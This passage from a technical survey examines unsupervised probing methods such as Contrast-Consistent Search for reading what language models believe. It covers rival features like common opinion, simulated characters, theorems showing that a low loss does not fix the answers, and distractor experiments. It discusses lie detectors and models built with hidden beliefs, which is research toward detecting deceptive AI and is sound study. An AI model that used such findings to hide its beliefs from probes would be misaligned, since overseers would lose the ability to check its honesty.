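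The difference matters when most people believe something false. Let x be "Lightning can strike the same place twice", which is true, and suppose most people think it is false. The table shows the output of four ideal probes and their loss under the original CCS formula.

| What the probe detects | Output for x | Output for ¬x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commonly believed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
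| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sentence x is true but not commonly believed, and its negation is commonly believed but false. Neither is both true and commonly believed, so the loss heavily penalises a probe for that combination. It penalises a probe for "true or commonly believed" even more, because both sentences qualify.

This holds for any property P. "True and P" gives opposite outputs only if the true half of the pair has P, and "true or P" does so only if the false half lacks P. Either combination can therefore satisfy the loss perfectly only on data where it matches truth. Such a probe may still fail on new questions, but the user could notice this without labels, because it would give both halves of a pair low values or both high values.

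Training may still find such a rival if there are few exceptions. If truth and common belief disagree on 5% of the pairs, an ideal probe for "true and commonly believed" has an average loss of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always returns 0.5. Gradient descent could settle on that rival if it were much easier to extract than truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann gave a longer list of rivals in their discussion of supervised probes, and most of the combinations on it fare no better:

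- "True and contains no negation" fails on every pair whose negated half is true.
- "True or ambiguous" fails whenever the question is ambiguous, because then both halves are.
- "True and easily verified online" passes on simple facts, where it coincides with truth, and fails on obscure ones.

"Accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X" are different, because neither requires the sentence to be true. Like common belief, they pass wherever the community or the person takes a side, even the wrong one. They fail only on questions where the community or the person takes no side, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

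The strongest rival, "true at world w", appears in a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025). A world here is a complete way things might have been, such as one in which Napoleon won at Waterloo. Exactly one of x and ¬x is true in any such world, so this property passes on every pair. The conclusion of the original argument therefore still holds, but the rivals that best support it are another person's opinions and the facts of another world.

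Levinstein and Herrmann do not seem to have addressed the gap in their example. A note in the 2024 journal version of their paper derives the identity the same way, and the 2025 paper lists a version of "true and easily verifiable" alongside "true at world w" without distinguishing the complement of a property from the same property applied to the negated sentence.

The identity does apply to a probe that combines the property with the form of the sentence, as in the example of long and short reviews. Such a probe outputs the property's value for the plain sentence and one minus that value for the negated sentence. In the lightning example, it would return 0 and 1, with no loss. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues rely on probes of this kind.

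Some experimental results also support the view that coherence is not enough. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a forum version of the 2023 paper, adds results for linear probes on LLaMA 30b. The probes reached a very low CCS loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were only 53–56% accurate. According to a note in the journal version, linear probes could not separate plain from negated sentences after normalisation, so they must have found directions that corresponded neither to truth nor to the presence of "not". It is unclear what, if anything, those directions meant. One of the two sets of negated sentences had only 550 items, while an activation has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe may have had enough weights to fit almost any way of sorting the pairs.

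Levinstein and Herrmann add that requiring a probe to obey all the axioms of probability would exclude some alternatives to truth, but far from all of them. It could exclude majority opinion, for example. Suppose one person accepts only A, a second accepts only B, and a third accepts both. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". A rule for "and" would penalise a probe that followed the majority here, but not one that followed the third person.

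### Simulated beliefs

A language model may represent simulated beliefs, which are what a person or character believes, whether or not they are true. In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that simulated beliefs are likely to have nearly all the properties, including consistency, that anyone would use to search for the model's own beliefs.

There are eight ways to label three unrelated statements, A, B and C, as true or false, and all eight are logically consistent. Each choice then fixes the labels of "not A", "A and B" and every other combination. A character who is wrong about B but right about A and C can be just as consistent as one who is right about all three. Adding logical rules to a probe's training may therefore not help, because the rules can exclude a confused character or a divided crowd, but not a consistent character who is wrong.

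Burns's test with unanswerable questions would exclude simulated humans, because they would have no opinion on those questions. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a very capable model might also simulate other very capable systems. It might even represent a near copy of itself that is wrong only about the question being studied, since imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. Such a copy would answer hard questions as confidently as the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues also suspect that some views appear in the activations only after a particular prompt, so a researcher could list every candidate found with one prompt and still miss the model's own view.

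One possible reply is that a model should put more effort into keeping its own beliefs consistent than into doing so for every character, just as people find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to keep up a detailed lie. The model's own view would then be the most consistent candidate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a highly capable model would have mostly coherent probabilities, because computing them is demanding. If they are right, a model's own beliefs might contain more small contradictions than a simple character's.

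Their attempt to observe the problem failed. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs, and looked for CCS probes that had learned the views of people with that stance. They found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. The hypothesis might be wrong, but Chinchilla might have been too weak, the code might have had a bug, or there might have been no robust direction to find. The results lowered the group's confidence, but most of them still thought the hypothesis 90–95% likely, and one member put it at 75%. Probes did learn a character's opinion when the prompt stated it, but that is an easier case than one where the prompt only implies the character.

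### Whether a model has beliefs of its own

The argument so far assumes that the model has a view of its own that the probe could miss. That may be false of a base model, one trained only to predict text. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022, in a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, that such a model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

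Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit but still need beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a model that only predicts words might do so partly by tracking what is true. Shanahan also held that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in response to evidence. In the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a model does this during training, and temporarily whenever a prompt contains new information.

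This reply makes it plausible that a predictor could have beliefs. Its authors claim no more than that, since they consider the question largely empirical. The reply doesn't show that the model has a single set of beliefs, because tracking what each writer thinks also helps predict text, perhaps more often than tracking the facts does. A commenter on the forum version suggested that, because a model has to be able to "wear many masks", a feature might represent truth under one style of prompt and something else under another.

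If a base model has only simulated beliefs, a probe cannot be faulted for failing to find the model's own, but it could still give wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even someone who only wants correct predictions, no matter whose beliefs they are, has to choose among the simulated views. Two simulated experts might agree on every question that people can check but disagree on the ones that matter. The group also suspects that a model made up only of simulated characters is even less likely to store its own knowledge in a special way. They wanted to detect deception by an agent built on a language model, and it makes more sense to think of such an agent as having its own view.

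The post names three things that would substantially change its authors' minds about unsupervised methods based on consistency:

- a demonstration, from a model's internal workings, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- a loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect that it will find the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

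At the time, they were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help implement alignment strategies, but only 70% confident about the wider class of methods. The last item on the list matters most for Burns's plan, because a small set of candidates is useless if nobody can recognise the right one.

### What a representation needs to count as a belief

A probe could answer every question correctly without revealing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes, because he buys and sells according to his own predictions.

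Scoring a CCS probe both ways and reporting the higher accuracy can involve the same reversal. If the probe tracks the opinions of a character who is wrong on 80% of the questions, flipping its answers gives a reported accuracy of 80%.

To rule out such cases, Levinstein and Herrmann use three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The third condition allows for false beliefs. The forecasts satisfy the first condition but not the second, since the uncle doesn't use them. Test accuracy is likewise evidence mainly for the first condition, since a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the feature the probe detects.

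One also cannot read the outputs of a CCS probe as the model's degrees of belief. At best, the method finds which statements the model accepts. Suppose the model's degree of belief in a statement is 0.6, and the probe returns 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation. The consistency term is zero, but the confidence term is 0.4² = 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the confidence term to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme values regardless of the model's confidence.

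Herrmann and Levinstein later set out four standards of their own, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy on questions whose answers one would expect the model to know. This resembles the principle of charity of the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who asked how to work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch. One has to start by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining.

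The second standard, coherence, requires the same method to work on combinations of sentences as well as pairs of opposites, and to give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" as for "the dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity means that one way of reading the activations works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler address earlier probes' failure on negated statements with a supervised classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. This suggests that a more careful method can generalise better, but it does not show that an unsupervised one would find the same feature.

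The fourth standard is use, which researchers can test by changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, shifted its activations from the supposed "true" side to the "false" side, or the reverse, and measured how the probabilities of its answers changed. If such changes regularly make the model's answers worse, the model was probably using the feature. But the test is harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar. Changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should make the model more likely to continue with "is". It is less clear how changing a belief should affect what a model says, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief to say opposite things.

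These standards would exclude many accidental directions, such as most of the million candidates in the example with twenty groups of facts, since the model would probably not use them. They are much less likely to exclude a direction that represents common opinion. Common opinion is accurate on uncontroversial questions, mostly coherent, and covers many subjects, and a model trained to imitate people is likely to use it. Even the intervention could succeed, because a model that answers as most people would should change its answer when someone reverses its representation of what most people think. The accuracy standard therefore has to include questions that most people get wrong in order to distinguish truth from common opinion.

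Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts from propositions, and propositions from the attitudes a system takes towards them. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a model that represents "Kill humans" or in one that represents "Don't kill humans", so knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify the proposition. Even when the proposition is known, the system might believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it.

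Contrast pairs help with the first of these problems. Both halves of a pair contain nearly the same concepts, so a probe that gives them opposite values must respond to more than those concepts. But consistency is weak evidence about the attitude. Someone who supposes that Napoleon won at Waterloo can reason from this as consistently as someone who believes it. Both "true at world w" and the simulated character pass the CCS test because they have the logical structure of belief, even though they lack the attitude.

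Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from beliefs that it holds but is not using, which it would encode in its weights. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A probe that reads activations can find only active beliefs. Burns had a related worry, that a future model might know a great deal without ever considering whether the sentence it is processing is true. Burns compared such a model to MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman knowledge has no connection to language.

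Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary, so a probe could fail to find a belief that the model has.

This definition is hard to apply to a chatbot. We can usually guess what an animal wants, and so infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in a plain conversation it only produces text, so there are no separate actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues add that model beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals, and that it is often unclear whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs or started a roleplay.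 They also accept that there may be no fact about exactly which of several similar beliefs a system has. If so, there may sometimes be no single feature that represents the model's own view.

They expect agents that take actions, such as coding models, to provide better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Another approach is to confirm what a model believes before testing a probe on it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. They found that many models earlier researchers had trained for testing lie detectors did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, which makes those detectors' successes and failures hard to interpret.

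## Proofs about the consistency objective

The property "true at world w" satisfies the CCS loss because it is coherent. Farquhar and colleagues proved, more generally, that for every possible set of yes-or-no answers to a set of questions, some probe gives those answers with zero loss. The answers don't have to be coherent with one another or depend on what the questions mean.

### A zero-loss probe for any set of answers

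Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. It could be whether the question has four words, or the result of a coin toss. The first theorem concerns the probe

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

where x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ is the "No" text. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h(q). To prove this, one only has to put the two values into the formulas for the loss and the answer:

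- Loss: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0, since h is either 0 or 1.
- Answer: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

In the following example, h is 1 if the question has four words and 0 if it has three.

| Question | Right answer | h(q) | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
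| Is iron a metal? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe is wrong about cats and Paris, but its loss is zero. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each has a zero-loss probe, including the one that gets every question right and the one that gets every question wrong.

A real probe's outputs come from a sigmoid function, so they can get very close to 0 or 1 but never reach them. Sigmoid inputs of 5 and −5, for example, give outputs of 0.993 and 0.007, for a loss of about 0.00004.

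### The same loss with different answers

The second theorem also covers trained probes, which do not reach zero loss. For any probe p and any chosen set of answers g, another probe has the same loss as p and gives the answers g.

The construction uses a continuous version of exclusive-or, the operation that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

If b is 0, the result is a, and if b is 1, the result is 1 − a. Let f(q) be the answer that p currently gives. The new probe is

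p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

The bracket equals 1 wherever the current answer differs from the chosen one. The new probe's output is one minus p's output in those cases and the same as p's output in all others.

Suppose p returns 0.9 and 0.2 for the cat question. The average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes", but g requires "No". Reversing the outputs by subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. The average is then ½(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15, so the answer is "No". The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases because it is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and the reversal changes only the sign of that number.

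The confidence term is why Farquhar and colleagues had to change the loss. The original term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is 0.04 before the reversal and 0.01 after it, so the two probes would have different losses. Their symmetric version is

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

The reversal exchanges p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, so the smallest of the four numbers stays the same. Both probes in the example now have a confidence term of 0.01 and a total loss of 0.02. A probe that must return a constant has the same loss at 0.4 and 0.6.

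The theorem's conclusion does not really depend on this correction. Swapping a pair's two outputs also reverses the answer, and it leaves even the original loss used by Burns and colleagues unchanged. The same result can therefore be proved for that loss by swapping the outputs only on questions where f and g disagree. The published proof also overlooks exact ties. If both halves of a pair get the same output, the average is 0.5 before and after the reversal, so the answer does not change. A trained probe would almost never produce such a tie.

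The second theorem shows that, however low a probe's loss is, probes with the same loss exist for every other set of answers. A low loss therefore doesn't single out one set of answers. Keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, is still a sensible way to discard failed runs.

### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems treat a probe as an arbitrary function from texts to numbers, but CCS uses a weighted sum of activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that such a probe can give every set of answers, or that training would find the necessary weights if they exist.

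A linear probe cannot always reach a loss near zero. Suppose an activation contains only two numbers. One is +1 or −1 depending on h, and the other is +1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No". Normalisation turns the second number into 0 everywhere. The first is the same in both halves of a pair, so the probe must give both halves the same output, and its loss cannot fall below 0.2. Now suppose the activation also contains the product of these two numbers. If h is 1 for half the questions, the product averages zero in both the "Yes" and "No" groups, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. It also changes sign between the halves, so a large weight on it brings the loss close to zero. Experiments in which linear probes learned deliberately inserted features suggest that models sometimes store such products.

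On a small training set, a linear probe may not need a stored product. Burns and colleagues trained on at most 600 pairs per dataset, or 1,200 activations, and an activation in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers. Schouten and Bloem note that having fewer samples than dimensions is common in this kind of work. If the only linear dependencies among the activations are those that normalisation creates, the weights can be chosen to give the texts any totals whose average is the same for the "Yes" texts as for the "No" texts. This restriction rules out answering "Yes" to everything or "No" to everything. For each of the other 2⁶⁰⁰ − 2 sets of answers, some linear probe has a training loss as close to zero as one likes.

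Most of these probes would have memorised the training pairs, and nothing would make them give opposite outputs on new ones. This is consistent with *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reports high losses on new questions and attributes them to severe overfitting. Removing the small penalty on large weights made those losses much worse. Burns replied that the difference between training and test questions isn't very important for an unsupervised method, because the training data can include the questions one wants answered. That is true, but it removes a useful check, because a low loss on the training questions does not even distinguish a feature that the model represents from a memorised pattern.

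With enough questions, a linear probe can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers. Its answer to each question depends only on the sign of the difference between the two activations along the probe's direction. If activations had two numbers, turning that direction through a full circle would change each question's answer exactly twice, so ten questions would allow at most 20 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. By the same kind of counting, with 40,000 questions and activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can produce fewer than one in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible sets.

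This limits the theorems, but it doesn't favour truth in particular. It mostly eliminates answers that follow no pattern in the activations, such as coin tosses. It would not eliminate common opinion or a character's view if the model represents that view linearly, and such a view would also pass a test on new questions.

### Who has to prove what

If the loss does not single out truth, any success must come from inductive bias. Farquhar and colleagues write in their accompanying post that the case for CCS is therefore "an empirical claim about inductive biases". They add, less confidently, that it is hard to put much faith in such biases for finding out what a model knows. They also know of no robust argument that any such bias leads to knowledge.

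A defender can answer that an existence proof about unrestricted functions is weak evidence about the restricted probes people train. Farquhar and colleagues think that defenders have the burden of proof, and that nobody has given a conceptual or theoretical reason to expect these linear probes to find knowledge and not many other things.

The argument by Burns and colleagues that few other features share the structure of truth is about features that the model represents, but h in the first theorem can be a list of coin tosses that the model has never represented. The proofs alone therefore do not refute the argument, although the 2023 paper presents them as part of a refutation. Refuting it also requires finding other features with the same structure in real activations. The theorems do show that a low loss is not enough to justify relying on a probe's answers to questions that people cannot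 check. The critics' claim that CCS finds the most prominent feature also needs evidence, because the theorems do not show which of the many solutions training will reach.

### The comparison with disentangled representations

Farquhar and colleagues briefly compare their result to an earlier one in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). A disentangled representation separates the independent factors that produced the data. For pictures of a simple shape, one number might represent only the shape's size and another only its position. Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can separate these factors for arbitrary data without supervision or further assumptions.

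Their theorem applies to two or more independent factors with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, but the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution. The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

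The variables u and v are also independent and normal with variance 1. If z₁ and z₂ can generate the pictures, so can u and v, because u and v determine z₁ and z₂. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair is real, and a representation that separates one pair mixes the other. The theorem also covers distributions that change when rotated, such as uniform ones, but the mixing is more complicated for these.

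As with CCS, many solutions satisfy the criterion equally well, so something else must determine which one is chosen. Neither result rules out success in practice, since real data may have structure that helps. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not identify the good models without labels. CCS users have the same difficulty when probes from different random seeds disagree.

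The analogy is weaker in other respects. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to every method that uses only unlabelled samples. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help. The theorems about CCS concern a single loss, but further requirements could exclude many of its solutions. For example, a probe that counts words would fail if it had to give the same answer to a longer paraphrase of the question.

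CCS also uses information that the earlier theorem excludes. The commentary lists three ways around the impossibility: explicit supervision, implicit supervision and inductive biases. Contrast pairs are arguably implicit supervision, because whoever builds them knows that the two texts give opposite answers. Locatello and colleagues mention methods that use known relations between samples, but leave them out of their study. So their result supports the point about inductive biases, but does not show that finding truth from contrast pairs is impossible.

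### Unique solutions and later results

Some later methods have a single best solution. EleutherAI proved this for VINC-S, its extension of the principal-component method. The VINC-S objective adds scores for variance, opposite values within pairs and agreement between paraphrases, with an optional score based on labels. Each score is quadratic in the probe's weights, so for a weight vector of fixed length, the best direction is the dominant eigenvector of a matrix computed from the activations. This direction is unique unless the two largest eigenvalues are equal. Its sign is arbitrary, so EleutherAI used labelled examples to decide which end meant "true".

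A unique solution can still be the wrong one. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), statistical identifiability means that training always gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that this representation also corresponds to a particular factor behind the data. An eigenvector method can have the first property without the second. On COPA, for example, the top direction that Schouten and Bloem computed was sentiment, and repeating the computation would give the same direction.

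Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a measure of relative consistency. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along a direction. One version divides the total of (s⁺ + s⁻)² over all pairs by the total of (s⁺)² + (s⁻)². The ratio is 0 when the halves are exact opposites and 2 when they are identical. Unlike the CCS loss, it doesn't reward directions along which nothing varies. The first theorem still applies, because a probe for an arbitrary h can also place the halves at exactly opposite positions. When there are fewer activations than dimensions, many directions can reach a ratio of 0, so the solution is no longer unique. The other version subtracts the totals, so it still favours directions with high variance.

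Stronger assumptions can remove more of the ambiguity. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proves that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, can nearly determine the components of a representation up to their order and signs. If truth were one of 1,000 such components, a user would still need about 11 bits of information to choose among the 2,000 combinations of component and sign.

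*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restates a theorem for a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under certain conditions, if two such models give exactly the same output probabilities, an invertible linear map turns the representations of one into those of the other. Any linear probe for one model then has an equivalent for the other, with the same answers and the same CCS loss. But the map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the two models may have different top principal components, and CCS training may produce probes that are not equivalent. The theorem requires the output probabilities to be exactly equal, and it applies only to the representation from which the model computes its output, whereas researchers often probe earlier layers. The paper also constructs models whose output probabilities are nearly identical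 but whose representations are very different and related by a nonlinear map, so a linear probe may be able to read a feature in one model but not in the other.

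## Experiments that add a competing feature to the text

The proofs do not show which of the many low-loss probes training will find. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took questions that unsupervised probes usually handle well and added text with a second feature unrelated to the right answer. The added text should make little difference if the probes find what the model represents as true, but if they find whichever feature is easiest to extract, they should switch to the new one when it stands out more than the right answer.

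The experiments used three models. Chinchilla predicts text from left to right, and its activations came from layer 30 of 80. The other two were T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had tested, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. Both models' activations came from the encoder. The questions came from three of the original ten datasets: film reviews from IMDb, yes-or-no questions about a passage from BoolQ, and short texts from DBpedia whose topic the model has to choose from two options.

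Each experiment compared a default prompt with a modified one. Farquhar and colleagues ran every method from 50 random starts on each prompt and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the lowest-loss run out of ten. The newer results therefore show how often CCS goes wrong, but not which feature a user would get by keeping the lowest-loss run.

### A random word after the answer

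The default prompt for film reviews ended by stating that the example's sentiment was "positive" or "negative". The modified version added the word "Banana" after this statement for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair ended with the same word, so a probe could use it only in combination with the answer, as in the earlier example of long and short reviews. Such a probe might classify every Banana review as positive and every Shed review as negative, which would be correct about half the time.

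With the default prompt, CCS, k-means and the top principal component all classified sentiment accurately on Chinchilla. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added to each review, the sentiment accuracy of all three fell to 50%. K-means and the top component instead separated Banana reviews from Shed reviews with high accuracy. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word 100% of the time. The others seem to have found neither feature, since CCS accuracy on sentiment was at chance.

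The results on BoolQ were similar, although accuracy there was not high even with the default prompt. On DBpedia, however, the right answer lay along Chinchilla's top principal component and the added word along the second, so k-means and the top component mostly kept giving the right answer. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. This exception fits the easiest-feature explanation well, because the same two words distracted k-means and the top component only where they made the larger difference to the activations. The top component follows the larger difference by definition, but CCS does not have to, which is consistent with its mixed results.

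T5-11B gave much the same results as Chinchilla on reviews and passages, but with lower accuracy. The added word had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, though some CCS probes still learned the word.

The result is less surprising than it looks because the probes read the activation of the last token, so adding a word also changes where they read. They read Chinchilla's activation at "positive" or "negative" with the default prompt, but at the end of "Banana" or "Shed" with the modified one. There, the activation is likely to encode the word the model has just processed and less likely to encode the review. Putting the same word after every review would have shown how much of the decline in the probes' performance came from the change of position.

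Logistic regression with labels suggested that the sentiment was still readable at the new position, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the same data they trained it on, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well by memorising. (The same caveat applies to its success at naming topics on T5-11B.) In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, and held out 30% of the data for testing. Logistic regression scored 94% on sentiment, while CCS averaged 53% and the top component scored 51%, so the sentiment was readable but the unsupervised methods missed it. Five other small models gave comparable results.

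### An opinion stated in the text

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a real dataset wouldn't have "Banana" and "Shed" scattered through it, and their second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and the reply "I think it is", completed with one of the two answers. The answer word was still the last token, so the objection about position doesn't apply.

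On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment at every layer Farquhar and colleagues tried, and mostly did so on the other datasets and on T5-11B.

T5-FLAN-XXL was again more resistant. One mention of Alice's opinion had too little effect, so the main test on this model used five, including sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." A further test varied the number of mentions from zero to seven. The probes followed Alice after a single mention with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after more with T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that training the model to follow instructions made it more robust, but they did not test this explanation.

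The effect of repetition is some of the best evidence for the easiest-feature explanation, because only the amount of text about Alice's opinion changed, while the reviews and the right answers stayed the same. If a probe's output matches the review's sentiment when Alice gives her opinion once, but matches her opinion when she repeats it, it is hard to argue that the probe's target was the truth about the review.

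The results of Laurito and colleagues count against the possibility that the repetition changed what the model represented as true, at least for small models. The prompt describes Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, so her insistence is evidence about the review. A model might therefore come to represent a review as positive because Alice said so, and the probe would then be correct about what the model represented. Laurito and colleagues asked six models directly for the sentiment of the reviews, with and without a single statement of Alice's opinion. If the models had generally adopted her random opinions, their accuracy should have moved towards 50%. Accuracy did fall from 68% to 59% on Mistral-7B, but it went from 59% to 60% on Llama-3-8B, from 93% to 92% on Phi-3, and from 54% to 68% on Phi-2.

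It is also unclear whether the probes detected an opinion at all. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the results could be explained equally well by a simpler feature, whether the text repeats the same word ("positive" or "negative") or uses one of each. The "I think it is positive" half agrees with Alice exactly when her opinion also contains the word "positive", so a probe for agreement and a probe for matching words would give identical answers. An experiment could separate the two by having Alice express her view in other words, such as saying she would happily watch the film again. If the probes still tracked her opinion, matching words could not be the explanation.

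Neither matching words nor agreement with Alice is the sentiment of the review, so this ambiguity does not support the semantic explanation. But it does limit what the experiment can show about simulated beliefs, because a probe that compares two words has not found a character's point of view.

The effect was also weaker when Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on sentiment and the top component 68%, compared with 85% for logistic regression. Most of the CCS probes were near chance on sentiment, but only a few had learned Alice's opinion instead. On the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Adding text can evidently make a CCS probe inaccurate without making it learn the added feature. These results are therefore stronger evidence that CCS is unreliable than that it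 finds the most prominent feature.

### An opinion the model has to work out

In the third experiment, the prompt opens with three worked examples in which Alice names the topic of a short text. In the default version, she is right each time. In the modified version, she is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the text explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". The real question follows. The text doesn't state Alice's answer to it, and the contrast pair ends with her choosing option 1 in one half and option 2 in the other. Half of the texts are about companies, and the rest come from the other 13 categories.

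This opening is the same for every question. A probe that follows Alice gives the wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. To make this pattern visible, Farquhar and colleagues used only the questions about other topics to decide which end of each probe's output counted as "right". A probe that followed Alice would then score close to 0% on companies, while one that had failed would score about 50%.

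On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's answer when the text was about a company. CCS remained fairly accurate on the other topics, so general inaccuracy doesn't explain this result. K-means and the top principal component mostly gave the right answer, even for companies. Farquhar and colleagues note that the activations still formed four groups, divided both by the right answer and by whether the text was about a company, and argue that these methods could also have split the data the other way. That is plausible, but the two methods did not do so.

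The other models did not show the effect. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high with both prompts. On T5-11B, CCS scored much higher on texts about companies than on other topics, where it scored about 60%, with either prompt. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS had mostly learned whether a text was about a company on this model.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on any of three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in every condition. A few were near chance, but none came close to 0% on companies. The top component was right about every text when Alice avoided companies. Yet the models themselves, when asked to complete the text, often gave the answer that Alice would give:

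| Model | Companies, default prompt | Companies, Alice avoids them | Other topics, default prompt | Other topics, Alice avoids companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

Burns and colleagues had hoped for a similar result from their misleading-prompt test, with the probe still finding the right answer when the model imitates someone who is wrong. This is better evidence than that test provided, because here the misleading text favours different answers for different questions and so gives the probe an alternative to learn. But the easiest-feature explanation predicts the same result, since the right answer lay along the top principal component. Laurito and colleagues think the two models' results most likely differ because Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may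 represent Alice's opinion more cleanly. Mistral-7B must have computed something about Alice's behaviour to imitate her, but this may have varied little at the layer they probed, three quarters of the way through the model, or appeared only in later layers.

Both halves of each pair report what Alice says, so if Alice always gives the wrong answer for companies, the true half is the one in which she gives the wrong answer. A probe that tracked the truth of the whole text would therefore agree with Alice and score near 0% on companies by the measure used here. The CCS probes that agreed with her answers on Chinchilla may have been detecting the truth about what Alice would say, so the result is not clear evidence that CCS picks out a false belief over a true one. It is still a problem for a user who wants to know the topic of the text, because CCS finds the topic from some random starts and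 Alice's answer from others, and its loss is not designed to distinguish them.

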